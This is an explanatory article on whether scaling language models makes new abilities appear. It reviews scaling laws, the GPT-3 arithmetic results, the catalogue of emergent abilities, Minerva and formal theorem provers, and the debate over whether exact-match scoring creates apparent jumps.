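# Does scale make new AI abilities appear? How demonstrations in mathematics, code and games are read

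## What does it mean to say that scale makes new abilities appear?

Large language models are programs that write text, code and mathematics by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have built successive generations with more computation, more training text and more adjustable numbers inside the model, and later generations have done things that earlier ones failed to do. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept of emergence across the sciences, reports that when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the models seemed to have capabilities that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible. A common explanation is that making the models larger created the new abilities. Researchers call such abilities *emergent*, though they disagree about what the word requires.

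### What developers scale up

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. It computes those probabilities from its *parameters*, numbers that start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that developers design only the network's simple structure and the training algorithm, and find out afterwards what the trained model can do.

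Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations in the whole run, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. *Scale* covers compute, parameters and data, while *size* means only the number of parameters. Chinchilla did better than an older model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute on a quarter of the data. So "a larger model" can mean the one with more parameters or the one with the longer training run, and these can be different models.

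All of this concerns *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The largest runs probably exceeded 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

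Computation is also used in two ways after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the attempt, and the training algorithm makes accepted attempts more likely. Pretraining, by contrast, makes the model more likely to produce text that resembles its data. *Inference compute* is computation used while the model is answering, and it doesn't change the parameters. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, try many times, or work inside a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that program the harness.

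The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from inference compute, and less from size alone. Before then, they came mostly from pretraining larger models with more data and computation. A system from 2026 that does something no system from 2022 could do will therefore usually differ in all of these ways.

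### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure pretraining by *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. They calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.13 to about 12%.

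Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows precise power laws as model size, data and compute grow. A *scaling law* in compute has the form

L(C) = E + a·C^(-b)

where C is training compute and a, b and E are constants that researchers fit to a series of small runs. The term a·C^(-b) shrinks as compute grows. E is a floor, the part of the error that stays however large the run, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Take invented but realistic constants, E = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1, and count compute in multiples of the smallest run:

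| Compute | a·C^(-b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.90 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the loss that remains above the floor, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Real fits are similar. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 27.4 billion training tokens, and 2.13 for one with 7 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, which takes about seventy times as much compute to train.

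The floor is an estimate, and an error in it distorts the exponent, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns. Current models may already be close to it. On one collection of recent text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 per byte for the best model it compares and a fitted floor of 0.317. (These figures are per byte of text, so they do not compare with the per-token ones above.)

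Such a law can predict loss very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. But the report also acknowledges that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Loss averages over everything in the text, so a large improvement in one skill may hardly change it. Suppose that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that the model goes from giving the right digit a 10% chance to giving it near certainty. The model is now much better at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000002, too little to notice on a scaling curve. A law fitted to loss has no term for addition, chess or proof. It gives reason to expect that a larger run will predict text better and, since many skills help in predicting text,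 that some of them will improve, but it can't be used to predict which ones or when.

### Formal domains

Many of the striking demonstrations come from *formal domains*, fields with exact rules in which a machine can check an answer. Examples include arithmetic, chess, code that comes with tests, and proofs in *Lean*. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows by the permitted rules. A person doesn't have to read the proof to know that it is correct, but does have to read the formal statement and its definitions, because the program cannot check whether they match the theorem people had in mind. Tests for code give a weaker guarantee, since they cover only the inputs that their author chose.

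Laboratories like to demonstrate new abilities in mathematics, code and games because success is unambiguous and easy to check. Graders can't disagree about whether a position is checkmate, as they can about the quality of an essay. The same check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, and at inference it can pick one good attempt out of a thousand bad ones. For this reason, Zhao expects extra inference compute to help most on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Formal domains therefore suit current methods best, and progress there may outpace progress elsewhere.

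A passed check establishes that the answer is right, but not how many attempts failed first, how much computation the attempts took, or what help people gave. The same is true of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

### Three definitions of emergence

Most of the argument relies on a definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who call an ability emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, they add, performance stays near chance until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. CSET observes that the short definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would make a professional basketball player's skill emergent, however gradually it grew, because the player lacked it at the age of five. Later usage has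 added suddenness. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe these abilities as ones that appear abruptly at a certain scale, then ask whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure should still count.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss on a broad range of text falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, while performance on a specific task can rise sharply at a scale nobody foresaw. They compare this with weather, where daily temperatures are harder to predict than seasonal averages. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

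Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take the word "emergence" from complexity science, where it has an older and stricter meaning. For example, a physicist can describe how water flows using pressure and density, without following single molecules, because the molecules together support a simpler description that still predicts well. For emergence in a network, they similarly require a new internal organisation that allows a shorter description of what the network does. The signs they list are reorganisation as components are added, a sharp transition between phases, compressed internal representations, new basic building blocks for encoding data, and generalisation to different tasks. A case needs to show only some of these signs, and it need not be abrupt.

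Whether three-digit addition counts as emergent depends on the definition. Wei and colleagues list it as emergent at 13 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues use it as a prime example of a specific skill that jumps while average performance changes smoothly. Krakauer and colleagues consider the same scores insufficient evidence of emergence, because accuracy doesn't show what changed inside the network. As it grows, a network might store more of the answers for the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, or it might form a procedure that adds digits and carries. Both could produce the same accuracy curve, but only the procedure would be a new organisation in Krakauer and colleagues' sense.

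Krakauer and colleagues treat OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence, although the definition of Wei and colleagues can't be applied to it because no one had compared small models with large ones. Researchers trained this small network only on legal move sequences from the board game Othello, and it turned out to hold an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues have reservations because another study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because the evidence that the network uses this representation to choose moves was weak.

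Havlík (2025) also starts from complex systems but is less strict. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík argues that the abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from the joint behaviour of many simple nonlinear units and nobody can derive them from single neurons. That may well be true, but it applies to nearly everything a neural network learns, including how to recognise cats, so it can't be used to distinguish an ability that arrived with scale from one that was there all along. Wei and colleagues' short definition is more useful for that purpose, provided that anyone who also means "abrupt" or "unpredictable" says so.

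### Four claims inside one

The popular reading of a demonstration, that a larger model gained an ability which was impossible before, combines four claims:

1. The ability was absent from earlier or smaller models.
2. It came abruptly, with little or no partial progress on the way.
3. Scale caused it, and not better data, a new training method, tools or more inference compute.
4. Nobody could have foreseen it from the models that already existed.

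These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be false while the others are true. An ability can develop gradually from nothing and still be due entirely to scale. It can also appear abruptly at a point that someone had predicted. Whether progress looks abrupt also depends on what is plotted. Zhao asks that anyone claiming emergence specify the series of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring rule, since a score that gives no partial credit can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

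The claim that smaller models lack an ability is also ambiguous, since it can mean that they cannot have it or that nobody has yet observed it in them. Wei and colleagues wrote that the abilities had "thus far" been observed only in sufficiently large models, and that smaller ones might acquire them later. They reported 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance. Better data or a different architecture may be the reason, but nobody had run the experiments that would separate their effects.

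Failing a test is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has about a 90% chance of failing all of a hundred tries. Chance also affects training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when in training a model acquires an ability depends on the random values it starts from, and that larger models acquire abilities earlier and in more of the runs. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string, so the result may not apply to difficult mathematics. It suggests that size can change the odds of learning something without setting a hard limit on it.

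Showing that a small model cannot do something requires an argument about the model itself. Wei and colleagues sketch one such argument, that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. But this limit applies to a single pass through the network, and a model that writes down intermediate results can spread the steps over many passes. In their table, three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters with prompting alone. The same table shows that, after further training to write out its working, a model with 40 million parameters, about 300 times fewer, already did better at eight-digit addition than it did without the working.

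## Which early results led people to say it?

The idea that scale creates abilities goes back to a few experiments from 2020 to 2022. Researchers gave the same test to several sizes of one model, and on some tests all but the largest one or two scored near zero. In the same years, scores in competition mathematics and formal proof rose much more gradually.

### GPT-3 and addition

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested eight versions of GPT-3 that had different numbers of parameters but were all trained on 300 billion tokens. They generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic. They put 50 solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and counted only exact answers as correct. Nobody had trained the models specifically on arithmetic.

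| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The first six rows alone give little reason to expect a model that could add three-digit numbers. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the ability. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The wrong answers often looked like failures to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

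But the ability arrived in stages. Accuracy rose sharply on two-digit sums one model earlier than on three-digit sums, and the largest model still got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. On two-digit sums, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with an instruction alone, 73.0% with one solved example and 55.5% with fifty. That 58-point range is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the two-digit column.

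Arithmetic was also unusual among the tests. On most tasks, Brown and colleagues found "relatively smooth scaling" with size.

### The catalogue of emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei and colleagues collected results like these from earlier work and plotted them all the same way. Each point is one trained model, with its training compute on the horizontal axis and its score on the task on the vertical axis. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. They also plotted the scores against the number of parameters and got similar curves, because most developers had increased compute and parameters roughly in proportion.

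Their table lists the scale at which each ability emerged. Some of the entries are:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
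| Answering truthfully on questions chosen to mislead models (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging the meaning of a word in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These figures mark the smallest tested model that clearly beat chance, and that model may still do the task poorly. For example, GPT-3 counts as able to do three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, although it got only 8.4% of the sums right at that size.

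The last row is perhaps the best single case for the popular reading, because more scale overcame what had seemed to be a limit of the design. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on WiC even at its largest size, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same general design, yet its WiC score jumped significantly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, with 780 billion training tokens in both cases.

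Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many fields. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. They called a task emergent only if two members of the team agreed that scores had stayed near random and then risen well above it. They admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

They used this method to list 25 tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, including unscrambling words, identifying irony and transliterating into the phonetic alphabet. More tasks became emergent with PaLM. But 58 tasks improved smoothly, including simple arithmetic and keeping track of the pieces in a chess game. No model did better than chance on dozens of others. About 40 didn't fit any of these groups, for instance because the test had too few questions.

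The labels with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, even though much of the later argument has been about reasoning and mathematics. Wei and colleagues had not expected that low share, and they found no clear pattern in which tasks showed a jump in performance.

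They also counted a *technique* as emergent if it helped only large models. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 10^23 operations, which for LaMDA meant 68 billion parameters. A researcher with only small models would have seen no benefit and dropped the method.

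These thresholds could change quickly, though. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Wei and colleagues compared the pattern to a phase transition, like water freezing, and the comparison became popular. Within four years, researchers had cited their work more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence*. In 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues still introduced emergent abilities as capabilities that appear suddenly past a threshold, though they also gave the main objection, that the suddenness may result from the choice of scoring rule.

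### Mathematics and proofs that improved gradually

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained the three PaLM models further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages and called the result Minerva. Its main test was MATH, a set of 12,000 school problems, many of them hard. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives no partial credit.

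| | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, before the extra training | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |
| Tokens of extra training | 164 billion | 109 billion | 26 billion |

Every row of scores rises with size, and none stays flat and then jumps. The extra training made a larger difference than size did. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, although its whole training, including the extra part, took about 55 times less compute. The largest Minerva got much less of the extra training than the others. With equal training, scores would probably have risen more between the second-largest model and the largest.

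Lewkowycz and colleagues also examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model didn't, using only cases where each model gave one answer clearly more often than any other. The smaller model made an error of reasoning or calculation in 152 of them and misunderstood the question in only 22. In the reverse comparison, they found just 15 problems that only the smaller model solved. The larger model seems to have been more reliable at things the smaller one could already partly do.

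Over time, however, the same result was a leap. The best published score on MATH had been 6.9%, and Minerva's 50.3% was far above what forecasters had predicted. So progress can be abrupt from one publication to the next and still be gradual across model sizes. (The published record was also out of date: when Lewkowycz and colleagues ran OpenAI's latest public model on the same test, it scored 19.1%.)

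MATH mixes easy and hard problems, so its average score could rise smoothly even if models learned to solve each kind suddenly, at different scales. A jump is easier to see in three-digit addition, which is a much more uniform task. Mixing doesn't always have this effect, though, since the average score across MMLU's 57 subjects also stayed near chance and then rose.

OpenAI's early theorem provers improved gradually too. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover called GPT-f for Metamath, a formal language like Lean but with much smaller steps. The model proposes up to 32 next steps, a checker discards the invalid ones, and the search continues from whatever is left to prove. They tested it on about 1,000 theorems held back from training. It proved 34.8% with 160 million parameters, 39.9% with 400 million, 42.6% with 700 million,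 and 42.4% with 1.5 billion. They weren't sure why the gains stopped, but suspected there were too few proofs to train on.

Other changes did as much as size or more:

- **Pretraining.** The 700-million-parameter model proved 31.6% of the theorems without any pretraining, and 42.6% after pretraining on web text and then on mathematics and code.
- **Retraining on its own searches.** The checker showed which proofs and intermediate goals had succeeded, and Polu and Sutskever trained the model on these results. Two rounds took the 700-million-parameter model from 42.6% to 47.2%, and the 160-million one from 34.8% to 40.7%, slightly above the untreated 400-million one.
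- **More attempts.** Going from 2 attempts per theorem to 32 raised the retrained 700-million-parameter model, with a longer search, from 42.9% to 56.5%.

For the larger model, adding the new proofs to the training data made little difference by itself (43.2% after two rounds). Most of the gain came from also training it to predict which goals it could prove, which made the search more efficient.

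Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, took the retraining further, using Lean and a single model size of 774 million parameters. In each round the model attempted thousands of theorems, a checker verified its proofs, and the team retrained the model on all the valid proofs it had found so far. People had to supply only theorem statements of varied difficulty, not proofs. On problems from school competitions, the share solved in one attempt rose from 28.5% to 33.6% on the validation set, and from 25.9% to 29.6% on a separate test set.

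Polu and colleagues ran a further experiment on artificial inequalities in seven grades of difficulty. One model was retrained over several rounds, while another made repeated attempts without learning from them. The retrained model eventually solved 6 of the 800 problems in the hardest grade, and the other solved none. They describe this as the emergence of new capabilities. Six successes are few, and failing in a limited number of attempts doesn't prove that the original model could never have solved one. The retraining used extra computation and data, but the model had the same number of parameters throughout. Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones, so their definition doesn't cover an ability gained this way.

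Polu and colleagues also briefly tried other model sizes. Larger models did better on a single attempt, but with a fixed amount of computation, taking more attempts from a smaller model often worked better.

### Weak points of the early curves

The first problem is that few models were tested. Wei and colleagues had results for four sizes of Gopher, and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, was about 40 times the size of the next, with 7.1 billion. On MMLU, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored at chance and the largest scored well above it. The curve would look the same whether performance climbed steadily between those two sizes or jumped at any point. GPT-3 had eight sizes, and most adjacent sizes differ by a factor of two or three. The largest two, however, differ by a factor of more than thirteen, and that gap takes up over a third of the logarithmic axis.

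Each point also came from a single training run, and chance can affect when a model learns a task. Without repeated runs, nobody could tell whether a model just below a threshold was too small or merely unlucky. Repeating runs at the largest sizes would have been very expensive.

The logarithmic axis is a less obvious problem, because it is the natural choice when compute varies a thousandfold, but it makes straight lines look curved. Suppose that accuracy on three-digit addition rose in proportion to compute, reaching GPT-3's 80.4% at the largest size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model would then score 0.6%, the 6.7-billion one 3.1% and the 13-billion one 5.9%. The real scores were 0.55%, 0.90% and 8.4%. On a logarithmic axis, both sets of numbers look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, although the hypothetical scores have no threshold.

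The way the graphs were drawn doesn't explain all of the early results. The result on two-digit addition most needs another explanation, because accuracy rose from 11.9% to 55.5% when model size and compute only doubled, which is steep on any axis.

Language models now do this kind of arithmetic routinely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 got every answer right in a test of simple addition and subtraction. It has fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that got 8.4% of three-digit sums, though developers now train models of this size on far more text. The threshold of 13 billion parameters was specific to GPT-3 and the way OpenAI had trained it, so smaller models could still learn to add.

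## Do the jumps disappear when performance is measured differently?

Exact-match scoring gives zero both to a model that gets three digits of a four-digit sum right and to one that answers with nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that scoring rules like this one produced many of the reported jumps. They define an emergent ability as one that appears both sharply and unpredictably as models grow. They don't deny that large models succeed at tasks where small ones fail. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and most later work on emergence responds to it in some way.

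### How exact match bends a smooth curve

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of the correct answer falls smoothly as the model gets larger. Then the probability that it gives to the correct token, p = exp(−loss), rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

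exact match ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy (p) from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors, but exact match only reaches 11%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 percentage points. Anyone who tracks only exact match will miss most of the progress and then see a jump. With longer answers, the jump is steeper and comes at a higher p. For 100 tokens, exact match is 0.6% when p is 0.95, 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999.

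Multiple-choice tests distort the curve in another way, even when the answer is a single letter. The grader gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct one from 40% to 49% leaves the answer wrong, but raising it to 51% makes it right. Zhao describes the general pattern as a hidden score that improves gradually, while the benchmark measures only how often it passes a fixed threshold.

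Schaeffer and colleagues also describe two sampling problems. A short test can't detect low accuracy, so a model that is right 0.2% of the time will probably score zero on 100 questions. And if there are few large models, researchers can't see the shape of the curve where it is steep.

### What the formula assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens of an answer are not independent, and in an appendix that the error rate varies from token to token. They keep the approximation, which assumes independence and a constant error rate, because its curves look like the published ones.

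The assumption can make a large difference. Take ten-token answers in which the model gets 90% of all tokens right. If it gets nine answers out of ten perfect and every token of the tenth wrong, exact match is 90%. If it makes exactly one mistake in every answer, exact match is 0%. Independence gives 35%. (Near the top it matters less: with 99% of tokens right, exact match must lie between 90% and 99%.)

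When errors cluster completely, so that each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals token accuracy. Exact-match scoring then doesn't make improvement look more sudden, and any jump appears in both measures. This could happen in arithmetic if a model either has a working procedure for a sum or doesn't.

Conversely, a partial-credit score can make a real jump look smooth when some tokens are harder than others. Suppose nine of the ten tokens are easy and one depends on a hard step, such as carrying a 1. If the model suddenly learns that step, exact match goes from 0% to 100%, but average token accuracy rises only from 90% to 100%, because the model already got the other nine tokens right.

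The argument also rests on the assumption that loss on the answers falls smoothly. Scaling laws support this for text on average, but Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that loss on the answers to one task is a different quantity. So the formula establishes that smooth improvement can look like a jump, but finding out whether it did in a particular case requires measuring that loss.

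### GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the arithmetic results that had made emergence famous. They tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered outside users at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

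They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed flat as models grew, then rose sharply. Under *token edit distance*, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

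So at least on these two tasks, the small models had some ability, although being right slightly more often than chance is of little use.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes how much the rescoring shows. Token edit distance measures how closely an answer resembles the correct string, which may have little to do with arithmetic. For example, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that writes 2724 may be only one token away but is wrong by 7,000. The survey also objects that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis for the larger test sets, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like part of a steady increase.

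A more basic limitation is that the set included no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's scores on two- and three-digit addition first rose sharply at 13 billion, so a smooth line through the four points doesn't rule out a jump within that gap.

The formula can be run backwards on the scores that Brown and colleagues published for all eight sizes. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits, and the sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four. If every digit were a separate, independent token, the cube root or fourth root of exact match would give the accuracy per digit:

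| Parameters | Two-digit sums, exact match | Implied accuracy per digit | Three-digit sums, exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 27% | 0.15% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 36% | 0.55% | 27% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 45% | 0.75% | 29% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 49% | 0.90% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 82% | 8.4% | 54% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 100% | 80.4% | 95% |

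This is generous to the theory, because fewer tokens per answer would mean less smoothing. The theory explains the flat part of the curve well, since what looked like no progress on three-digit sums becomes a slow climb from 20% to 31%. It explains much less of the jump. When the model doubled in size from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, implied accuracy per digit rose by 33 points on two-digit sums and 23 on three-digit sums. The previous step, a slightly larger proportional increase, added only about 5 points and 1 point respectively. Exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain the jump. The 13-billion model may have been a lucky training run, or the errors may have clustered.

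### The survey of BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test on the published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if the jumps come from the models, a task should show one under any reasonable metric, but if they come from the scoring, they should be concentrated under a few harsh metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored how abrupt each curve was by dividing the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible emergent ability. The paper also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had marked by hand. All of them appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% appeared under just two, exact match and the multiple-choice score.

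This evidence has two weaknesses. In their survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci call the cut-off for the automatic score very strict. A family of four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, while Schaeffer and colleagues required more than 100. The strict cut-off doesn't affect the list marked by hand. The 92% of jumps found under exact match or multiple choice also needs to be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks are scored those ways. If most tasks are, most jumps would appear under those metrics even if the metrics caused none of them.

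Schaeffer and colleagues also raise multiple comparisons as a problem separate from harsh scoring. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which allows up to roughly 88,000 combinations. With that many, some curves will look abrupt by chance.

The most direct part of this test used LaMDA, because BIG-bench had published that model family's outputs. When the team took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the *Brier score*, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth, so lower is better.

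Du and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that a Brier score can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither is any better than chance at identifying the right option. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and a smooth decline from 1.5 to 0.75 just shows a model becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues calculated the guessing level for the four LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model had beaten it. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores, so their conclusion about these four tasks is less certain than the general point.

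### Jumps made on purpose

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps three times in networks that process images, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any.

- **Reconstructing photographs.** Small networks compressed images and rebuilt them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then counted only images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, and the curve became a sharp rise.
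- **Reading handwritten digits.** Accuracy on single digits improved smoothly with size. When the network got credit only for classifying a whole group of digits correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.
- **Classifying handwritten characters.** Transformers, the type of network behind language models, showed the same effect when they had to get every character in a short sequence right.

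These experiments show that scoring can fairly easily create an apparent jump in real networks. They leave open how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported cases appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models.

### Tasks that stay flat on continuous metrics

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei gives the example of transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink as models grow. The loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities, without a separate scoring rule.

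Translation from French to English is a weaker example, though it often appears beside this one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* treats it as a jump under a continuous metric because researchers measured it with BLEU, which gives partial credit for runs of words that match a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU has thresholds, so it isn't smooth even though it gives partial credit. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words to match.

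Du and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on twelve tasks and plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight tasks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, and then began to rise:

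- the MMLU exam questions
- C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese
- GSM8K, mathematical word problems at school level
- a Chinese translation of GSM8K

The threshold was about the same for all four tasks and all three model sizes. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. They didn't do this for the word problems, so the result for mathematics still depends on exact-match scoring.

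They propose defining an emergent ability by loss: models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold, then performance above chance is zero while loss is above η, and grows as loss falls below it. With a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N as E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the floor and N₀ and α are fitted constants. So the ability appears once

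N ≥ N₀ · (η − E)^(−1/α)

This explains why a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size, and why the threshold in size can move. More or better data lowers the loss, so a smaller model can get below the loss threshold η. If the data are too limited, the loss stays above η however many parameters the model has. The 28 smaller models that the team trained on at most 500 billion tokens all performed close to chance on these four tasks.

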